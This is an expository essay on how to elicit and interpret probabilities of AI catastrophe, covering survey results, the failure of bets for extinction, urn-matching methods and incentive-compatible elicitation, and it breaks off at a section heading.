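# Eliciting Probabilities of AI Risks Without Betting

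## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe is

A stated probability of AI catastrophe is a number that someone gives for the chance that AI will bring disaster on humanity as a whole, whether through mass death, extinction, or a permanent loss of control over its future. Surveys collect such numbers from AI researchers, forecasters and the public, and some researchers volunteer them in the press. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gave "about a 50% chance" that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. A month earlier, CBS News reported a figure from a researcher at a leading AI company in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

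Neither figure is based on a record of past cases, because AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind. The usual way to find out whether people mean the probabilities they state is to ask them to bet, but this doesn't work for extinction because no one would be alive to collect. Researchers can instead ask people to match a risk to the chance of a particular draw from an urn or to compare it with other risks, and they can score forecasts in ways that reward honesty.

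The most recent figures from a standing panel come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) says the panel's members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports Wave 9 of the survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die within that period. Panel members gave the probability of an AI-related catastrophe under two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

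| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve to one. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause by 2100. The institute also calculated the share of each respondent's total risk that came from AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Respondents disagreed partly about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those with high shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine, while those with low shares treated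 the other routes as large, separate risks.

Those catastrophe medians are for experts only. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives medians for all three survey groups on a much smaller event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median member of the public 35%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) 70%. Within one wave of one survey, the median expert's "risk from AI" therefore ranges from 0.08% to 62%, depending on the event, the deadline and the scenario.

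### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

A larger set of numbers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of the latest round, held in 2024, and its subtitle sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement gives no figures for extinction, but the 2023 round, which was larger with 2,778 respondents, does.

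*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes that round. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. Each extinction question concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The team varied the wording around that phrase and showed each respondent one version, chosen at random.

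| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Respondents were also asked to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

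Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, the results could overrepresent people who were already worried about AI. Grace (2025), in an *FAQ* on the survey's methods, points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part in order to raise the alarm, so the participation of alarmed researchers does not by itself explain the headline figure. The check is weaker against the opposite bias. Grace knows of a few researchers who refuse on principle to take part, and their estimates are unknown, though she thinks there are too few of them to matter much.

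It is harder to say what the median measures, because the survey question covers both extinction and disempowerment. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for a small share of the answers, since some respondents wrote in other disasters. Writers who quote the survey often leave out disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists differing definitions of "doom" among the reasons published estimates disagree, yet it reports the mean of 14.4% as the researchers' "extinction risk" within 100 years, without mentioning disempowerment.

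The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the first ESPAI wording for the audience of an event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience's self-selection, and partly to an added parenthesis about AI development going "unimpeded", the use of bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

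### Credence, elicitation and calibration

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.05 in a claim thinks it has a 5% probability of being true. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a person to state a credence. ESPAI uses a very simple procedure for extinction. Respondents read the question and type a percentage, and the survey records it as typed.

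People can also hold a view about likelihood without having a number. A *comparative judgement* is that one event is more likely than another, less likely, or equally likely. Someone may feel sure that a pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity before an asteroid does, yet have no idea what percentage to put on either. Most alternatives to betting start from such judgements. Numbers also imply them. For example, a LEAP expert who assigns two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI is roughly committed to thinking that an AI catastrophe is more likely than all other kinds combined.

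*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, such as a port strike or a by-election upset. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about one of the ten will happen. If five happen, 10% was much too low. But it takes far more than ten forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one, because the results vary a lot by chance. Even when every event really has a 10% chance, none of the ten happens about 35% of the time (0.9^10), exactly one happens about 39% of the time, and three or more happen about 7% of the time.

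Therefore, only a collection of forecasts can be calibrated. A 10% forecast of human extinction has no set of similar forecasts to be grouped with. The best anyone can do is group it with the same person's other 10% forecasts, about elections or product launches, and hope that skill at those carries over.

### Belief, coherence and accuracy

When a researcher answers 5% in a survey about AI catastrophe, one can ask whether the number reports what the researcher believes, whether that belief is consistent with the researcher's other beliefs, and how well it predicts what will happen. People who argue about these surveys often confuse these questions, which require different evidence.

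A stated probability may not be an accurate *report* of what someone believes. A person may shade the number to sound responsible or alarmed. Others may have had no credence until they had to put one on the form. The lowest option on ESPAI's scale for prior thought about smarter-than-human machines was "I can't remember thinking about this", and someone who chose it may be making up a belief on the spot. Critics also suspect that some people who write 5% mean a far smaller chance, though Grace disputes this.

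*Coherence* is agreement with the rules of probability. A catastrophe by 2050 cannot be more likely than one by 2100, and a catastrophe caused by AI cannot be more likely than one from any cause. The LEAP medians satisfy both rules. A person's overall probability must also equal the average of their probabilities under each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Suppose someone shares the median expert's figures for 2100, which are 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, and thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress 75% (leaving out anything in between). Their overall probability must then be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If they say 8% when asked directly, at least one of their numbers has to change.

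ESPAI's wordings fare worse. One question asked about extinction caused by AI advances, and another about extinction caused by human inability to control AI. The second event is narrower, since people could also cause extinction by using AI they do control to build weapons, so it cannot be more probable than the first. Yet it received the higher median, 10% against 5%, and the higher mean, and the same happened in 2022. In 2023 the two means were about 2.7 standard errors apart, so the random assignment of respondents to questions is a poor explanation. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But if every respondent would have rated the narrower event no higher than the broader one, the medians of two large random groups should have come out in that order too. Perhaps the mention of lost control made people picture a vivid route to disaster, or perhaps some took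 the question to ask what would follow *if* humans lost control. Either way, a few words in the question doubled the median. The survey's two ways of asking about dates also produce conflicting answers.

A forecast of a 5% chance of extinction is compatible with both extinction and survival, and only a forecast of 0% or 100% could be proved wrong. Judgements of *accuracy* therefore have to rest on indirect evidence, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that much of theirs is discouraging. Their respondents know about AI but have no known skill at forecasting, and the answers vary so widely that few of them can be near the truth, whatever it is. Grace and colleagues add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly good, as it has been in other settings.

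A stated probability can be sincere, coherent or accurate without being all three. A person who assigns zero probability to every risk from AI is coherent and may be sincere, but could be badly wrong. Another might state a number for effect, without believing it, and happen to be close. Better elicitation can help people report what they believe and can expose incoherence, but it does much less to improve accuracy, because a faithfully reported belief can still be ill-founded.

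### The objection that nobody has a basis for such numbers

Some critics reject the whole exercise because, as Grace describes their complaint, even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. The complaint has force. A weather forecaster who says 30% has records of thousands of similar days, and an insurer has mortality tables. An AI researcher asked about extinction has arguments, some trends and a general impression of the field, but no method that a colleague could repeat for getting from these to 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

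One of Grace's two replies is that the survey shows some people who work in AI do worry about extinction. People have often said or assumed that none do, which would be a good reason for the public to relax. This reply succeeds even if the respondents' estimates are inaccurate, because it requires only that they said roughly what they thought.

Her other reply is that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already acting on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be, even if nobody writes it down. She says trustworthy quantitative models are better where they exist, but without them the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is deciding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defends subjective estimates on similar grounds, as inputs to priorities and policy.

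This shows that the decision will involve somebody's guess. Whether it should be the AI researchers' guess depends on how accurate they are compared with other people, which the survey cannot settle. Grace asks readers to treat the figures as rough estimates and to respond with more dedicated analysis rather than act on the exact numbers. ESPAI can give some support to a policy that makes sense at any risk between 1% and 20%, but not to one that makes sense at 5% and not at 10%, because a change of wording is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

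## Why bets fail to measure belief in catastrophe

Survey respondents have nothing at stake when they state a probability. Philosophers and economists have therefore tried to infer credences from choices that do have stakes, the simplest of which is a bet. Bets work tolerably well for rain and elections but fail for human extinction. The best-known fix produces a number that depends heavily on interest rates.

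### The fair price of a ticket

A ticket that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow, and nothing otherwise, has an expected payoff of x × £1 + (1 − x) × £0, or £x, for someone whose credence in rain is x. The textbook chapter *Probabilism* uses this example to infer that someone who would pay at most 30p for the ticket has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Rabinowicz and Eriksson call a bet fair for someone who would take either side of it, as buyer or seller. A purchase alone gives only a lower bound on credence, since someone who buys at 30p may have been willing to pay 60p.

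The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this price the definition of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes his definition, in which a person must name the rate p at which they would swap a sum S, paid only if an event happens, for the certain sum pS. That rate is the event's probability for that person. The definition also gives an argument for coherence. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in one event, 0.2 in another that excludes it, and only 0.5 that one or the other will happen. They would buy separate £1 tickets on the two events for £0.60 in total and sell a £1 ticket on "either" for £0.50, losing £0.10 whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

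The price someone will pay for a bet can misrepresent their belief even about rain, because an extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. *Probabilism* describes someone who owns £1 and gets the same benefit from any doubling of their wealth. Their credence in rain is one half, and a ticket that pays £1 if it rains costs 40p. Buying it would leave them with £1.60 or 60p, and on a logarithmic scale the possible loss (0.51) outweighs the possible gain (0.47). They refuse, and an observer would wrongly conclude that their credence was below 0.4. De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, but the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that people may not bother about trivial sums.

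Ramsey's own method, from 1926, avoids money. He starts by finding a proposition to which the person gives probability one half. It has to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the person doesn't care in itself whether it is true, as with the toss of a coin. Take two prizes, A and B, of which the person prefers A. One gamble gives A on heads and B on tails, and the other gives B on heads and A on tails. If u is the value the person puts on a prize and p is their credence in heads, indifference between the gambles means that

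p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B) = p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(A).

This simplifies to (2p − 1)(u(A) − u(B)) = 0. The person values A more than B, so p must be 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives a slightly longer version of this derivation.

An even chance makes it possible to put prizes on a scale, since someone who is indifferent between a prize C and an even chance of A or B must value C halfway between A and B. The scale can then be used to measure their other credences. If a person is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble that gives A if X is true and B if it is false, their credence in X is (u(C) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B)), where u is a prize's value on the scale. For example, suppose someone values a fortnight's holiday at 100, a weekend away at 30 and staying at home at 0. If they are indifferent between the weekend and a gamble that gives them the fortnight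 if it rains and leaves them at home if it doesn't, their credence in rain is 0.3.

In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024), Elliott classifies Ramsey's approach as decision-theoretic because it infers beliefs from choices, which beliefs and desires jointly produce. The other family Elliott describes, the epistemic approaches, starts from relations among beliefs, such as being more confident of one thing than of another.

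### When nobody can collect

Inferring people's beliefs from their choices requires knowing how much they want the prizes, and the event they are betting on can change that. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explores this problem through a case famous among decision theorists. Mrs. Smith faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants his honest opinion of her chances. He thinks they are even. A decision theorist tries to find out his opinion by offering him bets.

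Suppose that if his wife died, Mr. Smith would enjoy every pound half as much. Write k for the value of a pound to him if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't, so that here k = 1/2. At a price q, a £1 ticket on her death brings him a gain of 1 − q if she dies and a loss of q if she lives. He is indifferent when p·k·(1 − q) = (1 − p)·q, which gives a fair price of

q = pk / (pk + 1 − p).

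With p = 1/2 and k = 1/2, the price is 33 pence, and the decision theorist reports that Mr. Smith thinks she will probably live. In another of Baccelli's variations, nothing would matter to Mr. Smith after her death, so k = 0, the price is zero, and he appears certain that the operation will succeed.

Extinction sets k to zero for everyone. Someone who gives it a 1% chance and someone who gives it a 90% chance would both pay nothing for a ticket that pays out on extinction, and both would sell such tickets for a penny. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* reports that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in the UK placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Whoever accepted the bet could do so without any view on how likely that was.

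Ramsey's method doesn't help, because his formula assumes that each prize is worth the same whether or not X is true. Baccelli argues that methods like Ramsey's either can't express the problem or suffer from it too. The problem also affects scoring rules, which are effectively bets because they reward forecasters according to the outcome. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices, such as what Mr. Smith would prefer in hypothetical circumstances. Nau (2001) disagrees in *De Finetti was Right*, arguing that there is no number for pure belief behind the betting rates. That view may be good enough for a financial market, but applied to extinction it would mean that the most alarmed and the most relaxed researcher have the same probability, zero, although they plainly disagree.

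If most people survive a disaster, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity, which the LEAP survey asked about, the winners of a bet on it could still collect. But money might be worth far more or far less to them than before, and nobody knows k well enough to correct for the change.

Bets are also a poor measure of belief over long horizons, because money tied up in a wager can't earn a return elsewhere. LEAP's questions run to 2050 and 2100. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* compares betting on Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers for charity, with leaving the same money in a charitable investment account. Someone 60% sure of winning breaks even on a six-year bet and should turn down a longer one. The limit rises to 16 years at 75% confidence, 32 years at 90%, and 75 years at 99%. Someone can therefore be very confident about an outcome in 2100 and still refuse to bet on it.

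The parties also have to agree on who won. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes a bet that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky, who suspects that AI will dramatically change the world economy for better or worse, wins $5,000 if certain extreme changes occur in at least one year. One is a change in gross world product measured "conceptually, as opposed to officially", which counts if Caplan finds it plausible that it occurred. Karnofsky is therefore relying partly on Caplan to judge fairly two decades from now.

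Many people don't like to bet. *Credence*, an introduction to stating probabilities, mentions the embarrassment of losing and the feeling that gambling is immoral, and suggests imagined bets against a roulette wheel of known odds instead. Others bet for reasons unrelated to how likely they think the event is. In an example from *Betting odds* (2015), Smith backs inflation above 5% at 50 to 1 with one person and offers 25 to 1 on the same event to another. He gains 25 times his stake if inflation passes 5% and breaks even if it doesn't, so he would want both bets even if he thought high inflation very unlikely.

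### Paying the pessimist first

Money still has value before a catastrophe, so someone who doubts the catastrophe will happen can pay a pessimist now, and the pessimist can repay a larger sum later if the world survives. Because repayment is due only if the world survives, someone will be around to collect it.

Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of AI. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017).

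To see what credence would make this worthwhile, let x be the sum the pessimist receives now, y the sum due if the world survives, and p the pessimist's credence that it won't. Let d be the discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar due for certain on the repayment date. The pessimist breaks even when x = (1 − p)·d·y, so

p = 1 − x/(dy).

A pessimist with a higher credence than this expects to gain from the bet. If Yudkowsky valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, d would be 1 and the break-even credence would be 1 − 100/200 = 50%. If he discounted the future at 5% a year, $200 after 13 years would be worth $106 to him in 2017, and the break-even credence would be about 6%.

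In 2026 Caplan made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) gives the terms as $250 up front against $500, again adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. The table shows the break-even credence for both bets, treating the second as four years long although it is slightly shorter.

| Yearly discount rate, after inflation | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colbourn, 4 years |
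|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 8% | below 0% | 32% |

Over 13 years, the discount rate outweighs the belief in determining whether the bet is worth taking. A person who discounts at 8% should take Yudkowsky's side even if they are certain that the world will survive, because it is a loan at a lower rate. Caplan made much the same point in 2017, when he called the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles by 2030. The shorter bet is much more informative, because at any ordinary discount rate Colbourn would need a substantial credence in catastrophe to accept it.

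Even that reading assumes that the pessimist can't borrow at a lower rate elsewhere. In the comments on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the wager differed from any other loan. A bank also goes unpaid if the world ends. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at 5% after inflation, he would have owed the bank $189 in 2030 instead of owing Caplan $200, so he should have preferred the bank whether p was 1% or 99%.

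Caplan criticizes "AI doomers" on this basis, saying he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, though on their own view they obviously should. The criticism has some force against people who expect extinction very soon. A 50% chance of extinction within four years is about 16% a year, which gives a loan at 5% an expected cost of about minus 12% a year. But for a person who gives extinction a 10% chance over 13 years, the expected cost falls only from 5% to a little over 4% a year, which is too small a change to justify borrowing heavily. Most of the researchers in the surveys gave probabilities closer to the 10% case, so their ordinary finances are almost no evidence about their sincerity.

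The written terms of the 2017 bet raise further doubts about what it measures. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He would therefore win even if AI had permanently taken control but left some people alive, whereas the ESPAI question counted permanent disempowerment as a disaster. The terms also single out AI as the cause, but Caplan noted that he couldn't collect after any end of the world, so in practice he is betting that the world will survive every danger. He also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. Another commenter thought the most likely reason for Caplan to lose out was that one side would forget or not bother to settle, and a third pointed out that a debtor's creditworthiness may depend on how firmly he believes the end is near.

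Yudkowsky wrote that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" on his part. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and he proposed the wager, half in jest, to use Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive. The terms don't establish that he gave the end of the world a 50% chance by 2030, or 6%, and he never stated either number.

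### Questions that suit a bet

People usually defend betting on the grounds that it punishes careless talk. The economist Alex Tabarrok made this argument in "A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit", an essay that *Betting odds* cites. A pundit who has to back a prediction with money will think harder about it, and two people who want to bet must first agree on the claim in dispute. Caplan, for example, dismissed his first summary of the dispute with Karnofsky as "vague poetry" and then gave the literal wording.

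In a bet on extinction, this tax falls more heavily on the pessimist. If he exaggerates the danger, he will have to pay up publicly in 2030. A doubter who dismisses the danger too lightly loses only a sum he could have spent in the meantime, since nobody will be left to hold his mistake against him. The amounts have also been small. One reader of Caplan's post remarked that staking a trivial share of one's income over so many years is not a costly signal of sincerity.

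Bets work much better for AI questions that a public result will answer within a few years, if the winners will still be able to spend the money. One of the bets Yudkowsky lost in 2016 was on the match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. He had bet against AlphaGo, on the same side as the superforecasters, and no one could dispute the result.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a much larger bet. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Two others, including the economist Benjamin Moll, staked $240,000 that it won't. The break-even credence is 60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000) = 20%, so if both sides are betting on their beliefs alone, MacAskill's side puts the chance of such growth above 20% and Moll's side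 puts it below. The outcome still affects the value of money, but only moderately. If a dollar were worth 13% less to the winners after 15% growth, the break-even credence for MacAskill's side would be about 22%.

A market in such bets could price very fast economic change and help people decide how much weight to give rapid progress. But neither side of the growth bet has staked anything on how likely a catastrophe would be if that progress came.

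## Matching a risk to a chance device

A person who can't usefully bet on an AI catastrophe can still compare it with an event of known chance, such as a draw from an urn. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, some red and the rest white, and someone will draw one without looking. The questioner asks the person whether a catastrophe or a red ball seems more likely. If the red ball does, the questioner replaces some red balls with white ones, and if the catastrophe does, the questioner replaces some white balls with red ones. The questioner repeats this until neither event seems likelier than the other. The share of red balls is then the person's *matching probability*, which ideally equals their credence.

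### One complete search

In the table, an imaginary researcher considers whether AI will cause a catastrophe, as the LEAP survey defined it, by the end of 2100.

| Red balls in 100 | Which seems likelier? | Credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Red ball | Below 50% |
| 25 | Red ball | Below 25% |
| 10 | Red ball | Below 10% |
| 1 | Catastrophe | Between 1% and 10% |
| 5 | Red ball | Between 1% and 5% |
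| 2 | Catastrophe | Between 2% and 5% |
| 3 | Neither | 3% |

The researcher only makes comparisons and never has to come up with a percentage. Together, the seven answers put the credence at about 3%. The search deliberately drops from 10 balls to 1 because people who only move down from 50 might stop too early, and a number that is clearly too low gives them a lower limit. A second search starting from 1 ball can check the result, since it should end in the same place.

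An answer of "neither" is a match only if the two events seem equally likely to the person. Someone who says "neither" because they have no idea hasn't given a match, and someone who would say it at 4, 5 and 6 balls has given a range of probabilities.

An urn of 100 balls is also too coarse for some of the LEAP answers. Matching the median expert's 0.08% for 2030 under slow progress would take 8 red balls in 10,000, and probably few people have an intuitive sense of how that differs from 16 in 10,000.

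Decision analysts, who help organisations put numbers on uncertain events, often use a probability wheel instead of an urn. The wheel is a disc with two coloured sectors and a pointer. The analyst widens or narrows one sector until the person thinks the pointer is as likely to land there as the event is to happen. People can see the chance instead of counting it, which works well in the middle of the scale. It works less well for small probabilities, because a 3% sector is only 11 degrees wide and a 0.08% sector is less than a third of a degree.

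The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Morris DeGroot used chance devices as reference experiments, or standards for measuring every other uncertain event. Lindley used an urn. DeGroot used a number picked at random between 0 and 1, with intervals of equal length equally likely, so that he could also match credences that fall between whole numbers of balls. A credence of 3% corresponds to the chance that the number falls below 0.03.

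The best-known popular version, the equivalent bet test, adds an imaginary prize. Julia Galef presents it in *The Scout Mindset* (2021), adapting it from the decision analyst Douglas Hubbard. The reader imagines two ways to win the same large sum. One bet pays if a claim is true (Galef uses a claim about self-driving cars). The other pays if the reader draws the right ball (Hubbard used a spinning dial). A reader who prefers the draw thinks the claim is less likely than drawing the right ball, and tries again with a lower chance of winning the draw until neither bet seems clearly better. The test helps people put a number on a view they already hold, but it adds no evidence about self-driving cars.

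### How a prize distorts the match

The prize doesn't distort the match in Galef's example because money buys about as much whether or not self-driving cars arrive. A catastrophe would make the prize worth less, which distorts the match much as it distorts the price of a bet. As before, p is the person's credence in the event and k is the fraction of its value that the prize would keep afterwards. The chance of a red ball is m, and the prize's ordinary value is set to 1.

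A ticket on the catastrophe pays only if the catastrophe happens, when the prize is worth k, so the ticket is worth pk. A ticket on the red ball can pay either way. It is worth m × (1 − p) for the cases without a catastrophe plus m × pk for the cases with one. The person is indifferent between the tickets when

pk = m × ((1 − p) + pk),

which gives

m = pk / ((1 − p) + pk).

With p = 20% and k = 0.1, the match is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. Someone who believes the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening therefore appears to believe the chance is about 2.4%.

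| Credence | Match if k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.1 | k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 0% |

This is the formula that gave the price of Mr. Smith's bet on his wife's death, with a chance in place of a price. If the questioner knew k, they could calculate the credence as p = m / (m + k(1 − m)). But a match of 2.4% could come from someone with a credence of 2.4% who expects the prize to hold its value, or someone with a credence of 20% who expects it to lose nine-tenths of its value. Everyone's answer is zero for extinction, as it is with bets.

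Asking only which event is more likely avoids these problems because it involves no prize, so it is the right version to use for a catastrophe. Its weakness is that nothing rewards an honest or careful answer. A researcher who wants to sound alarmed can stop at 20 red balls as easily as they can type 20% into a survey. A real prize would not fix this for extinction, even if k were not a problem. In *Experimental methods*, a review of methods for measuring beliefs, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) doubt that participants would believe a promise of payment after the Earth's destruction.

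### Karni's mechanism

For events that people will live to see, a real prize can make it in their best interest to match the risk honestly. The economist Edi Karni analysed a procedure for this in 2009. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* traces the idea to a 1961 paper by Smith, and Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, finds it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work.

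Healy presents the procedure as a list of 100 choices. In row 1, the participant chooses between $20 if the event occurs and a 1% chance of $20. The chance rises by one percentage point per row, reaching 100% in row 100. The participant names the row at which they would switch from the event to the known chance. The experimenter then picks a row at random and gives them the option they chose in that row.

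A participant with a credence of 30% should switch at about row 30, because no false answer can improve their chance of winning the $20. If they claim 50% instead, it makes no difference unless the experimenter picks a row in the thirties or forties, where they would be left with a 30% chance when they could have had a better one. If they claim 10%, they risk accepting a chance of 15% or 20% in place of their 30%.

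Because both options offer the same prize, it doesn't matter how much the participant values an extra dollar. This removes the problem of the cautious person who turned down a 40p ticket on rain despite a credence of one half. *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) describes a general principle for eliciting honest opinions from people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, which is to reward them with a better chance of a prize.

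The incentive is weak for small errors, though. If the experimenter picks evenly from the whole range of chances, a participant who reports r when their credence is p lowers their chance of winning the prize by (r − p)²/2. Reporting 50% instead of 30% lowers it by two percentage points, or 40 cents when the prize is $20. With the same prize, reporting 3% instead of 1% costs less than half a cent. To study rare events, an experimenter needs a much larger prize or a list that covers only low chances.

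Healy cautions that the experimenter must be able to observe whether the event occurs, and prove it to the participants, before the experiment ends. He knows of no method that strictly rewards honesty about other events and suspects that none is possible. Karni's mechanism could therefore measure beliefs about an AI model's score on a test next week, but not about a catastrophe by 2100.

### Unknown odds and rare events

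Even with a trustworthy prize, people may treat known and unknown odds differently. In an example Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*. An ambiguity-averse participant's match will be too low because, as Charness and colleagues explain, they will prefer a chance device to an uncertain event even when the device's chance is a little below their credence.

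A second match, for the event *not* happening, can reveal ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds. The two matches add up to 100% for someone who is neutral about unknown odds. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) shows that ambiguity aversion makes them add up to less. Suppose someone matches an AI event at 25% and its absence at 65%, for a total of 90%. If ambiguity aversion lowered both matches equally, the person's credence in the event is 30%.

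That equal split is an assumption that works badly for unlikely events. Baillon and colleagues describe a second tendency, which they call insensitivity, in which people treat uncertain events too much like fifty-fifty bets, so their matches for unlikely events are too high. They recommend measuring these attitudes with events whose probabilities lie between 5% and 95%. Most of the median answers about AI catastrophe lie at or below the bottom of that range.

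Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, tested how people match small probabilities. They showed 99 students in the Netherlands a bag containing an unknown selection of tickets numbered from 1 to 200. Each student chose six numbers, then gave the known chance that matched the chance of drawing a particular one of them, or any of several. Half of the students could win €300, and the other half could lose €300 that the experimenters had just given them. A student who thought all numbers equally likely should have matched one number at 0.5% and all six at 3%. The vast majority gave higher matches.

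The students may have thought their own numbers were lucky, so the researchers checked whether the matches added up. The match for one number plus the match for three others should equal the match for all four. The sum was too high by a median of 0.15 percentage points among students who could win money and 0.75 among those who could lose it. About a third of the students were close to neutral, and the rest overweighted rare events, some severely. In a follow-up that asked for one choice at a time instead of showing a list, the median excess among students who could win money fell from 0.15 to 0.05. This is mildly encouraging for a search that changes the urn one step at a time.

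Overweighting raises the matched probability of a rare catastrophe, while ambiguity aversion and a devalued prize lower it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

One correction is to drop the chance device and ask people to compare two events with unknown odds. *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) did this with 82 students in December 2012. The students chose between €50 if the temperature in Rotterdam on a certain January afternoon was below some value and €50 if it was above it. The researchers looked for the value at which each student was indifferent between the two.

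In their model, a person values each bet at f(P), where P is their credence in the winning event and f is an increasing function that reflects their attitude to unknown odds. When the person is indifferent between the two bets, f(P(below)) = f(P(above)). Since f is increasing, the two credences must be equal, whatever the person's attitude. The average dividing point was 2.6°C for Rotterdam and 0.2°C for New York, and similar questions let the researchers estimate the rest of each student's beliefs. The correction relies on the same f applying to both bets. It also still uses a prize, so it can't remove the distortion that arises when a catastrophe makes the prize worthless.

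Asking only which event is more likely probably avoids some of these distortions, but not all. A person who isn't betting has less reason to avoid unknown odds. But Baillon and colleagues interpret insensitivity as a limit on how well people understand uncertainty, and removing the prize wouldn't remove that limit.

### Experiments on paid and unpaid answers

If payment greatly improved people's answers, the lack of it would be a serious problem for questions about catastrophe. Several experiments have compared paid matching with unpaid reports and with quadratic scoring, which deducts money in proportion to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome.

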